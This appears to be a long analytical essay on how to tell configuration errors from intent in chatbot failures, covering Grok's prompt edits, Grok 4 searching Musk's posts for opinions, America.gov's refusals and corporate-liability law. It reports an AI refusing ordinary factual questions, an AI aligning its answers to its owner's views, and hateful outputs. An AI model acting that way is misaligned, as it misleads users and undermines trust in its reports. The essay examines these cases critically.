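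A configuration error is no evidence about a company's politics only if the same error, with the same content, was equally likely at a company with the opposite politics. The hospital's mix-up of two address lists easily meets this condition. xAI's old instruction about offending politically correct people does not, because a company that disliked jokes that offend such people would have been less likely to have that sentence in its code.

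People also judge intention partly by whether they dislike the result. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants the profit. In another version, the program helps the environment instead, and nearly everything else stays the same. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about help said he had not helped it intentionally.

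Knobe found a similar difference when he gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

The chairman is reckless in the sense used earlier, but most people called the harm intentional. So critics who say that a company "deliberately" released an offensive chatbot may mean only that it knew the risk and didn't care. Proving that nobody wanted the offense would not answer them. The experiments also suggest, though Knobe did not test this, that if two people agreed on everything a company knew, the one who disliked the chatbot's politics would be quicker to call the result intentional.

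Blaming a machine can reduce outrage. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies, most of them about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. In one, 770 Americans read that either a personnel specialist or an algorithm had given women lower ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage averaged 73 when a person was responsible and 61 when an algorithm was. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the person, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in outrage.

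The benefit to the company is less clear. In another of the studies, before people heard of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a person. After they heard of it, outrage at the company was 64.5 with the algorithm and 60.2 with the person, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. But when participants compared two companies that had discriminated, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly. They were also less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

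What people know about a developer can determine whether they are less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's. Bigman and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm came from a firm known for hostility to women, and others that the firm was known for treating women well. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 5.83 for the hostile firm's algorithm and 4.96 for the other firm's, compared with 5.85 when a human had discriminated. The developer's reputation works much like a starting probability. Readers who already distrust Musk may react to a Grok failure as if a person had written the post, while those who trust him may see a machine fault.

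Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, those who said they knew more about AI tended to judge the algorithm more leniently. If this holds for chatbots, engineers will tend to accept the error explanation more readily than the public. They may be right to, since they know how easily software fails, or they may be overlooking the people who decided how to test it.

### One standard for Gemini and Grok

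Musk is the clearest example of a double standard. Built In reports that he has repeatedly accused other AI companies of letting "woke" political correctness corrupt them, but when Grok gave answers that Peterson considered woke, Musk blamed the internet. If training data can make Grok lean left against xAI's wishes, it can do the same to Google's and OpenAI's models. Musk's critics are also inconsistent if they blame the data for a left-leaning answer but assume the owner ordered a right-leaning one.

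Snoswell states that every major AI system reflects its creator's worldview. He attributes the racism of Microsoft's Tay to manipulative users and poor safeguards, but he treats Grok differently because Musk's public statements make it easy to connect Grok's behavior with his beliefs. When other companies' chatbots fail, he writes, we are "left guessing" whether the cause was leadership, caution, regulators or an accident. Using Musk's statements as independent evidence is reasonable, but it gives an owner who keeps his opinions private more benefit of the doubt than one who posts them every day, even if both interfere equally with their chatbots.

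People can apply one standard to Gemini and Grok and still reach different verdicts, because the evidence differs. Google admitted that it had chosen to make Gemini show a range of people, so nobody needs to infer that from the pictures. xAI denied approving the February and May edits, but it had several incidents within months, which is strong evidence against bad luck. Ben Thompson relied on a leaked video of Google's executives to argue that the company's culture had shaped Gemini. The guidance for Grok's trainers is better evidence than that video because it concerns the chatbot itself, so anyone who accepted the video should accept the guidance too.

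Dean Ball suggests imagining the same prompt at a rival company, which is a good check for a single case. A stricter check is to write down the chances of an incident under A, B and C before learning which company was involved. Nobody seems to have asked commentators to do this, or compared what the same people wrote about Gemini in 2024 and Grok in 2025, so it is hard to know how common double standards were.

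In Convovo's experiment, Grok and GPT received the same question on the same day, so their answers are easy to compare. Anyone who takes Grok's 92% for Republicans as proof that Musk rigged it should explain why GPT's 97% for Democrats does not prove the same about OpenAI's managers. The hidden instructions in Grok's queries might justify judging the two cases differently, but someone would have to read them first.

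## What the fix shows

A system prompt or configuration error may explain how a failure happened, but it doesn't explain what the developer did next, once its staff knew about the bad answer and had to decide what should replace it. Deleting an embarrassing answer is weak evidence of a company's values, since almost any company would do it. The replacement is better evidence, because the company usually had several to choose from.

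Outsiders first have to establish that someone made a repair, though, and in one prominent political case of 2026 they have not managed to.

### America.gov's first two days

On September 29, 2026, President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using information from about 29,000 government websites. The White House's National Design Studio built the site on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok, and the General Services Administration runs it, according to *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026).

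The chatbot soon contradicted the president who had just unveiled it. *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (ABC News, 2026) reports its answers to Associated Press questions about several of his favorite subjects. The chatbot said that widespread fraud had not changed the outcome in 2020, and that nobody may be elected president more than twice, as Trump already had been. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that it also contradicted Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden.

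Then the chatbot began to refuse. On Wednesday, CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed its AI chatbot" so that it would no longer debunk Trump (Raw Story, *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies*, 2026). *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, Axios, 2026) and *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) both reported that other people got more confusing results.

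| When | What the chatbot did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | Answered that grocery prices had not fallen sharply since January 2025 | Legum |
| During Trump's launch speech | Refused "political questions" about the 2020 election, his impeachments and his felony convictions | ABC News |
| Tuesday afternoon | Refused the question about grocery prices | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Answered questions of this kind again | Legum |
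| Wednesday morning | Refused a reporter and her editor on the 2020 election, January 6 and Barack Obama's birthplace, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden won | Lotz |
| Wednesday | Refused a question about voter fraud in 2020, but denied that inflation under Biden was the worst ever | The Straits Times |
| Late Wednesday afternoon | Answered the reporter's questions again | Lotz |

The White House told Lotz that the site would "continue to be updated to provide Americans the most accurate and reliable federal information." It did not call any of this an error or say whether anyone had changed the chatbot's instructions. The General Services Administration did not immediately answer her questions about its guardrails, and the administration does not seem to have explained the refusals since.

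One reasonable innocent explanation is that the site's designers may have wanted to keep it out of politics, since people will use it to find out about passports and Medicare and, from 2027, to apply for them. Amazon had Alexa decline to promote candidates for much the same reason. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, told Lotz that a model may answer or refuse a borderline political question by chance. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds for refusing political questions, and according to the site, it may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

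This assumes that the chatbot had an instruction to avoid politics. If the instruction was there from the start, Tuesday morning's answers were a mistake and the refusals were intended. If somebody added it while Trump was speaking, it was a reaction to the answers the chatbot had just given reporters.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for one changed answer than for several in a row. Lotz and her editor each received three refusals in a row. If each question had an even chance of being refused, the probability of all six refusals would be 1 in 64. But the editor may have received stored copies of Lotz's refusals, which would leave only three independent results, with a probability of 1 in 8. Stored answers can also delay the effect of a change, but they can't explain why the chatbot started refusing a question it had been answering.

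A more critical explanation is that somebody wanted the chatbot to stop embarrassing the president. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded an organization that evaluates AI systems, accepted that chance might be responsible, but told Lotz that the guardrails could also be "shaping the output to be ideologically aligned" with what Trump or his party wants. The chatbot's refusals give her some support. It declined to answer questions about grocery prices, which are ordinary federal statistics, and about the winner of a certified election, which is a matter of official record. It told Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results." Trump's own 2025 executive order said that AI should be "truth-seeking" and "neutral," according to Newstalk ZB, and a chatbot that met this standard could say who won in 2020.

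On the other hand, a rule meant to shield Trump should have consistently stopped the chatbot from rejecting his claims about inflation under Biden. On Wednesday it refused to answer Dale on the subject, Raw Story reports, but it told another reporter that inflation had not been the worst ever, according to The Straits Times. The chatbot also started answering again within a day. Critics can say that the administration retreated once reporters noticed, but we would also expect the answers to return if the refusals had been unintended.

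The headline of *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) says the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the article does not establish who did what. I think deliberate tightening is more likely than chance, since the refusals began during the launch and spread across several subjects, but its purpose is much less clear. Someone could have tested this by asking the chatbot whether grocery prices rose under Biden and whether they have fallen under Trump. A rule against politics should block both questions or neither, while a rule protecting Trump would block only the second. Nobody seems to have published such a test from those two days.

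### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI's handling of Grok 4 is easier to judge because the company said what it had changed. It released the model on July 9, 2025, the day after Grok's posts about Hitler, and users quickly found that it looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When someone asked which side it supported between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. It did the same for abortion and immigration, but not when someone asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

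Grok's prompt did not tell it to search for Musk's posts. For contentious topics, the prompt asked for sources representing all parties. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that an update in July told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts. If so, Grok was following an instruction when it searched for them. But The Decoder found no such instruction, and eWeek's article also wrongly says that a rogue employee was blamed for the Hitler posts.

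xAI explained the searches on July 15, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion. It also knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said and aligned itself with that. This fits what users had found by changing a single phrase. When they asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and even produced tables of arguments for and against.

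If the explanation is right, nobody chose this behavior, so xAI had a stronger case for the first premise than in February or May. The second premise failed because the fault was in the model. xAI acknowledged this in a note in the prompt: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works." Days earlier, it had insisted that the Hitler posts were independent of the underlying model.

The searches themselves are weak evidence of xAI's values. Grok checked what Musk had posted before giving an opinion, a habit it could have picked up from public writing about who owns xAI or from raters who preferred answers that agreed with him. One way to separate these possibilities would be to see whether other companies' models, when asked for an opinion, search for their own chief executives' statements. If only Grok did so, its training would need explaining.

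The repair is better evidence, and it favors the company. xAI added a line telling Grok to base its responses on independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI." It also wrote in the prompt that following Musk was not the right policy for a "truth-seeking AI." xAI had to do something because the searches had become a public joke, but it could have hidden them from users or told Grok to refuse such questions. Instead, it told Grok in a published prompt to disregard Musk's views, which would be an odd choice if it wanted Grok to agree with him.

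### Which way the prompts moved Grok

Other edits from the same weeks look worse for xAI. The New York Times recorded what each change did by putting xAI's old system prompts back into Grok and repeating the same political questions. The intermediate steps, which The Decoder describes, reveal more than the overall shift to the right.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer, citing a lack of "neutral statistics." In June, Musk complained that Grok was answering on X that the right had been more violent, a claim several studies supported. With the July 6 prompt, which told Grok to be politically incorrect, it said that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

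heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update after the Hitler posts moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that the company reversed the shift within days. For example, Grok said on July 8 that there were "potentially infinite" genders. By July 11, under a new prompt that told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. On July 15, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

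Musk's promised repairs show the same tendency more crudely. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning." The new answer was low fertility rates, one of his best-known worries, according to WBUR (2025). The question has no official answer, so the original response was not an error in the usual sense. A company worried only about bias could have had Grok describe several threats and explain who worries about each.

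xAI's defenders can say that it was correcting a chatbot that leaned left. The Times noted that studies find a left lean in most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as eWeek reports. The newspaper also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without the editorial prompts, and The Decoder describes its answers as much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. If those two lean left, so perhaps did the unprompted Grok, and pushing it to the right could have brought it closer to the center. This is a decent defense of the general direction. It doesn't cover the answer about political violence, where the edit replaced a claim that studies supported with one that they contradicted.

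A company that blames a prompt wants people to conclude that the model is sound, and the unprompted version does seem to have been fairly moderate. If it was, the slant in the public version came from instructions that xAI staff wrote. This is a general problem for the error explanation, because a fault in the configuration is closer to somebody's decision than a fault in the model.

Those decisions did not always work. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok was "not that easy to control" and that it criticized Musk every day. This limits what we can infer about xAI's wishes from Grok's answers. It matters less when we infer them from the edits, because an edit meant to make Grok more conservative shows what its writer wanted even if it fails.

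xAI's decision to restore the "politically incorrect" prompt a week after the Hitler posts is harder to interpret. Restoring a removed instruction is normally a sign of intention, and everyone at the company must have known the danger by then. But xAI had also run its ablations and blamed three other lines. If it believed that result, it had removed the published instruction as an emergency precaution, and restoring it was consistent with the result. So the restoration shows that xAI still wanted provocative answers, but not that it wanted antisemitic ones. Whether it was reckless depends on whether staff first tested the restored prompt on the threads that had triggered Grok's posts, and reports of the change don't include that information.

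The Times sent its 41 survey questions directly to the model, so its tests also left out the posts, searches and extra code that shaped Grok's replies on X. If the Times took its prompts from xAI's published history, its reconstruction of early July lacked the old instructions that the company blamed.

### What published prompts can check

xAI had promised after the "white genocide" replies to publish its prompts, which should have let outsiders test its next excuse. The record misled even a careful reader. On July 10, Willison (2025) gave his "best guess" that two instructions in the published prompt, including the one about politically incorrect claims, were the root of the Hitler posts. Two days later xAI blamed a different set of lines, and he added a correction, noting that they had never appeared in the published history.

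Willison called xAI's practice of publishing its prompts by hand "clearly not adequate for the job" and wanted the public copy to update automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt. This would prevent delays and forgotten edits, but it might not have revealed the July fault. By xAI's account, the software added old text to an otherwise correct prompt, so a copy of the stored prompt would have shown no error. To reveal such a fault, a company would need to publish the instructions as the software finally assembles them for the model, without the user's words.

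Willison was just as ready to correct a charge against xAI. An anonymous user had reported that Grok 4 Heavy, which came with a $300-a-month plan, refused to show its system prompt and confirmed that it had instructions not to. Willison contrasted this with Igor Babuschkin's remark in February that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected. He then found that the cause might be a display fault, because the prompt contained formatting tags that the interface failed to show. In a second update he added that the text another user had extracted might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching, and that it was impossible to tell. Part of the evidence that xAI was hiding the prompt was therefore a chatbot's description of its own instructions, which is no more reliable than Grok's talk of a rogue employee, which had favored xAI.

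It is unclear from public reporting whether xAI's repository has kept up with the prompts the company ran in 2026. xAI was still publishing prompts in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, but a published prompt can be months old. Anthropic dates the prompts it publishes, so readers can at least see which version was supposed to be in use when something went wrong.

OpenAI has relied more on its public rulebook, the Model Spec, which had grown to 187 pages by February 2025. It includes sample answers that follow or break the rules, and it bars models from lying, even "by omitting important context," according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. TechRadar doubted that anyone can decide which context is important without taking a side. A rulebook helps outsiders judge whether an answer met the company's standard, but if the company blames a sentence in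 the prompt, they can't use the rulebook to check whether that sentence was there at the time. Lotz points out that the public can't see America.gov's instructions or guardrails.

### Judging a repair

How quickly a developer fixes a problem can show whose complaints it takes seriously. Shortly after Biden left the presidential race in July 2024, Grok gave users false information about state ballot deadlines. Grok began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov only after five secretaries of state wrote to Musk in August, according to Fortune (2024). The answer about civilization, which had annoyed Musk, changed overnight. These are only two examples from different years, and xAI may have become better at making quick changes in between. A fair comparison would cover every complaint about Grok over several months and measure how repair times varied with who had complained. Faster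 repairs are also not always better, because although turning off a chatbot that praises Hitler should take minutes, a new political instruction written overnight has had almost no testing.

The clearest way to see the direction of a repair is to compare the repaired chatbot with how it behaved before the failure. OpenAI returned to the earlier version of GPT-4o, which restored the previous behavior and so raised no new question about what the company wanted. When a repair gives a chatbot a new position, as with Grok's answer about fertility, somebody has chosen that position and should be able to defend it.

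Companies sometimes have good reasons to fix things silently. For example, people could learn to evade a new hate speech filter if the developer described exactly how it worked. But this doesn't justify hiding a change in how a chatbot answers questions about an election or its owner. When Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X in April 2025, users could only guess whether the new caution was deliberate. By contrast, when the company published its line about ignoring Musk's opinions, anyone could repeat the old questions and see whether it worked.

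A repair may also fail to reach the cause. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued after the Hitler posts that a small change to the prompt can't push other companies' models into Nazism. He thought that even if a prompt had triggered Grok's posts, this showed that xAI had a looser approach to safety. If he is right, deleting the faulty lines stopped the posts, but another bad instruction could lead the model to produce similar ones.

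xAI's repairs to Grok 4 had a similar weakness. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and gave that as its name. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked." Outsiders can find out how deep such a repair goes by asking questions that nobody has complained about yet. If Grok had stopped looking up Musk's opinion of Israel but still consulted his posts before commenting on a strike at a car factory, xAI would have fixed only the example in the news.

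## How law assigns a state of mind to a company

A court can order a company to hand over logs, emails and test results that outsiders rarely see. Judges have also heard similar claims of error before, since companies were blaming dishonest employees and faulty systems long before chatbots existed. But the legal question is often narrower than whether a company has bad values, and it varies by rule.

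Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers questions about local elections, and its owner has spent weeks attacking a candidate for mayor. One night an engineer whose job is editing prompts adds a line falsely stating that the candidate takes bribes. Company rules require a second engineer's approval, but the software lets the team skip it. The team has done so 60 times this year, mostly to fix small faults, and its managers know. The engineer doesn't ask anyone for approval because she thinks the owner will be pleased. By morning, 40,000 people have read the accusation. The company deletes the line within an hour of the first complaint and calls the edit unauthorized.

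### Paying for an employee's wrong

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. In *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023), James Edelman, a judge on the High Court of Australia, distinguishes two ways a court may hold a company liable for what its staff do. It may attribute the employee's liability to the company, or it may attribute the employee's act and state of mind. Vicarious liability in the strict sense is the first kind, so the court doesn't have to decide what the company wanted or knew.

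Whether an employer is liable for an employee's wrong depends mainly on how closely the wrong was connected with the job. In 2014 an auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, angry about a disciplinary warning, published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. Morrisons had given him the data to pass on to its outside auditors. Thousands of the colleagues sued, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta rather than his employer's business.

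The invented company would have a much weaker defense. Its engineer edits prompts as part of her job, used access the company had given her, and wanted to please its owner. If the candidate sued for defamation, the company would probably have to pay, and he might also be able to sue it directly as the publisher. An executive who said she was only trying to help would weaken the defense further by tying her edit more closely to her job. xAI's account of the February 2025 edit has the same drawback. Igor Babuschkin said the employee thought the line about Musk and Trump would help, which distanced the leadership from the edit but made it look more like ordinary work.

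Once a court decides that the employee did wrong in the course of her job, the company owes the same amount even if its owner was horrified and its review process was excellent. A judgment against the company would therefore not show that it had bad values or was careless.

### A culture that tolerated the offense

Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and Australia's Criminal Code lets prosecutors look for one in a company's culture. Section 12.3, which the Attorney-General's Department's *12.3 Fault elements other than negligence* reproduces and explains, covers offenses that require intention, knowledge or recklessness. A company has the necessary fault if it expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorized or permitted the offense. Prosecutors can prove this in four ways:

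- The board of directors committed the offense knowingly or recklessly, or authorized it.
- A senior manager did so, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent this.
- The company had a culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" breaches of the law in question.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey that law.

The Code defines culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company, or in the part of it where the events took place. This is broad enough to cover unwritten assumptions that staff share. A court may also consider whether the employee reasonably expected that a senior manager would have approved the offense. Zvi Mowshowitz suspected that the employee behind Grok's February edit had done what he thought the boss wanted. Australian prosecutors could use that as evidence if the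 employee had committed a crime.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company's culture can supply the guilty state of mind when no individual had one. The legal scholar Eric Colvin argues that it can. The Attorney-General's Department disagrees and gives the example of a construction company that neglects safety, where a crane driver breaks the safety rules and kills a fellow worker. The company could be guilty of manslaughter through negligence. To convict it of murder, the department argues, prosecutors would have to show that the driver had the state of mind required for murder and that the company's culture tolerated breaches of the law against murder, not just of safety rules. The department sees no way to tell corporate murder from corporate manslaughter without considering the driver's state of mind.

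Courts have rarely had to apply the culture provisions, so the crane driver example is still a better guide than any decided case. When Australia's attorney-general ordered a review of corporate criminal law, the terms of reference mentioned the complexity of these rules (Australian Law Reform Commission, 2019).

If knowingly publishing a false accusation against a candidate were a crime, prosecutors would first have to prove that the engineer knew the accusation was false. The 60 skipped reviews would then be of limited help, because they show that the company tolerated breaches of its own rule, not of election law. The owner's attacks might be better evidence. The engineer had some reason to expect him to approve of a false accusation if he had circulated rumors he knew to be false, but hardly any if he had only criticized the candidate's housing policy.

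Under this rule, a court comes closest to judging a company's values, especially when prosecutors rely on a culture that encouraged the offense. When they rely on the company's failure to maintain a law-abiding culture, the court is closer to judging whether the company took enough care.

For crimes of negligence, a court may add together what several people did. Under this rule, set out in the Attorney-General's Department's *12.4 Negligence*, a company's conduct can be negligent "when viewed as a whole" even if no individual was negligent. Inadequate management, control or supervision can be evidence of the company's negligence. At the invented company, one person built a review step that the team could skip, another ignored the list of skipped reviews, and a third left political questions out of the tests. Each lapse might be excusable, but together they let one person publish anything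 overnight. Similarly, Christian List's three-judge court can reach a verdict that none of its judges would have given.

### Reading a purpose from a system

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, thinks courts can often find a company's state of mind without examining what any individual was thinking. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) calls her theory systems intentionality. A company has no natural mind, so it pursues its purposes through systems of conduct, policies and practices. The company reveals what it intends and knows by adopting and using those systems.

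She compares this to following a recipe. We can tell that a cook means to make a cake without reading the cook's mind, even if a machine beats the eggs or a helper hopes the cake will fail. A cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes has to prove that this was a mistake. The claim becomes less believable each time the cook produces pancakes again without changing the recipe.

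Bant allows for real accidents. The cook's usually reliable food processor may have broken down, or a relative may confess to sabotaging the mixture. Quickly correcting the problem also supports a claim that it was a mistake. For this point she draws on Peter French, who argued in later work that a company's response to a harmful event affects its responsibility for it.

Her theory applies to configuration because she treats missing steps and default settings as evidence too. She argues that in an automated system there may be little point in looking for one responsible employee, since the defaults and limits the company chose already show its preferences. An engineer who omits a safety test because managers designed the release process without one is following the system, whatever her private opinion of it.

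The High Court of Australia considered this kind of reasoning in 2024, in a case about Captain Cook College, a private college that sold online courses. Students paid with government loans, and the college paid recruiters a commission. Some recruiters enrolled people who did not understand that they were going into debt, or who could not read well enough to study. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Productivity Partners Pty Ltd* (2025), the college knew this and had two safeguards. Its staff phoned new students to check that they understood the loan, and withdrew unsuitable or unreachable students before the fees fell due.

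The safeguards worked, and about half the students withdrew in time. But the recruiters disliked the checks and began sending students elsewhere. In September 2015 the college stopped making the calls, let recruiters phone in with the students instead, and ended the withdrawals, after which its income rose sharply.

In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia had to decide whether the college's conduct was unconscionable under consumer law. The judgment lists "corporate systems liability" among the phrases the judges considered, and they dismissed the college's appeal. Justice Michelle Gordon cited Bant's work and wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. In a separate opinion, Justice Edelman accepted that the college might not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake, but it had chosen to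 enroll them as a means to higher profits, and he counted that as intention.

It is less clear how many of the seven judges accepted the theory. Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, counts Justices Steward and Beech-Jones as supporting Gordon's reasoning. With Edelman's related approach, that would make four. Bant herself calls their endorsement only arguable and notes that much depends on how later courts interpret the case.

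Courts will have to decide when a system counts as the company's own. Edelman wrote of systems built with the authority of senior people, while Gordon wrote that a system may develop "organically as a practice." Bant prefers Gordon's version because a company could otherwise train and reward staff for misconduct and then plead that its directors did not know. If no senior person had authorized the hypothetical team's skipped reviews, the company might still disown them under Edelman's version, but under Gordon's the habit of skipping reviews may be enough to count as the company's system.

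Later developments have mostly extended the theory. In April 2026 a judge of the Supreme Court of Victoria approved it as a way to prove a public body's state of mind, according to the University of Western Australia's *Totoev Pty Ltd v Melbourne Water Corporation* (2026). The claim was for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of public power. Bant's *Rethinking Public Responsibility* (2025) applies the theory to Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Ministers and senior officials had claimed individual mistakes, ignorance and incompetence, but she argues that the scheme as a whole points to a culpable state of mind. Cheong thinks English courts already reason about systems in some cases without saying so.

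The invented company could fairly call its engineer's sentence an error, because a single edit is not a system. The 60 skipped reviews are harder to call an error, but as at the invented news company, they are evidence of what the company prioritized, not of a wish to smear anyone. Captain Cook College dropped safeguards that had worked, knowing what they prevented, whereas the invented company never enforced its safeguard and its earlier edits had done no harm. A court would have much better reason to infer that the company accepted false accusations if they had appeared three times and managers had still left the review step optional.

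Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster gives reason not to infer intention from repetition alone. Bant would answer that a company can use a system deliberately without intending each of its results, and that a court must decide from the details whether it intended them. NASA's engineers believed they still had a margin of safety, whereas Captain Cook College's own safeguards were evidence that it knew the risk.

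The theory can also help a company. A lower appeal court found that the recruiters' misconduct toward four particular students was not the college's own unconscionable conduct. When the college learned of those cases, it withdrew the students from their courses and canceled their debts.

### Failing to prevent a crime

In Britain, a company can be guilty of an offense because someone acting for it committed a crime and it did not have good enough measures to prevent it. Parliament applied this rule to bribery in 2010, to helping others evade tax in 2017, and to fraud at large organizations in a law that took effect in September 2025. For bribery and fraud, the person must generally have meant to benefit the company or, for fraud, one of its clients. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any director knew about the crime. The company has a defense if it proves that its procedures were adequate,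 under the bribery law, or reasonable, under the fraud law. A court may also accept that it was reasonable to have no procedures against fraud.

A small London refurbishment firm, Skansen Interiors, tested the bribery defense in 2018. Its managing director had paid bribes to win contracts worth £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped another and reported the matter to the police. The firm argued that with about 30 employees and a policy of dealing honestly, it did not need elaborate procedures. The jury convicted it anyway. By then the firm was dormant, so the judge imposed no punishment.

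Skansen's new management had shown rather good values by going to the police, but this could not save the firm because the jury had to consider the procedures the firm had before the bribes. A company with cynical directors and excellent controls might have had a defense. Liability for these offenses therefore depends on the care a company took, so testing and review are central in a way they are not under vicarious liability.

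The present offenses would not cover the invented engineer's edit, because a political smear is neither bribery nor a fraud they list. They might cover an employee who told a chatbot to lie to customers about fees. If lawmakers extended the approach to false claims about candidates, the invented company would have trouble proving its defense. Its rule required a second approval, but its software let staff skip that step, and managers had 60 warnings that staff were doing so. Proof that the company had tested the chatbot's answers about every candidate would help its defense.

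Changing who made the edit, and why, changes the outcome more under some rules than others.

| Who added the false accusation | Vicarious liability | Culture as fault | Systems intentionality | Failure to prevent, if extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker with a stolen password | No, because no employee did wrong | No, because nobody in the company committed an offense | Probably a real error, unless managers knew of the weakness and kept it | No, because the hacker was not acting for the company |
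| An engineer with a grudge against the company, who evaded a review that normally worked | Probably not | No, unless the culture tolerated such lies | Probably a real error | No, because she did not mean to benefit the company |
| The engineer who hoped to please the owner | Probably | Only if the culture tolerated such lies | Shows a preference for speed, but probably not an aim to smear | Probably |
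| The same engineer, on the owner's telephoned order | Yes | Probably, if he also manages the company | The order is better evidence than the system | Probably, though prosecutors might charge the company directly |

### Cases about what chatbots produce

In an early case in 2024, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by blaming its chatbot, which had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-fare ticket. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to find that the airline bore grieving customers any ill will.

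A company can also win such a case by showing care. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and had worked to reduce its errors. The journalist also had not believed the story.

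Ignored warnings make an error much harder to excuse. In April 2025, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck alleged that Meta's chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol and kept making false statements for months after he told the company. A Meta executive apologized publicly, and the two sides settled that August, so no court decided whether Meta had ignored him.

In November 2025, French prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, one of which said that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of sexual images. The Commission is mainly examining whether X took enough care, so it can find that X did not assess a risk without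 finding that anyone wanted the result.

In the United States, the largest claims concern sexual images rather than political opinions. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product, and that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature." If Virginia can prove that, its case will resemble the one against Captain Cook College, where managers gave up protections they knew were working because they cost the college business. If Grok never had those safeguards, Virginia will need other evidence that managers knew the risk.

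SpaceX's AI subsidiary, one of the defendants, replied that such images have no place in Grok. It said it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Like Microsoft after Tay, it blames users, but that leaves open whether it should have expected the misuse.

New Mexico sued xAI, X, SpaceX and Musk personally on December 1, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (MadRobot, 2026). The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real residents, including children. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children* (Willis, 2026) reports that this case also relies on consumer protection law.

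*New Mexico Sues Elon Musk and xAI Over Grok Images of Children* (Faisal, 2026) describes the complaint, which alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly warned xAI and Musk that Grok was prone to making such images, even when nobody had asked for them, and that managers dismissed or ignored the warnings. No court has yet tested these claims. If Grok did produce such images unprompted, blaming bad actors would not explain them.

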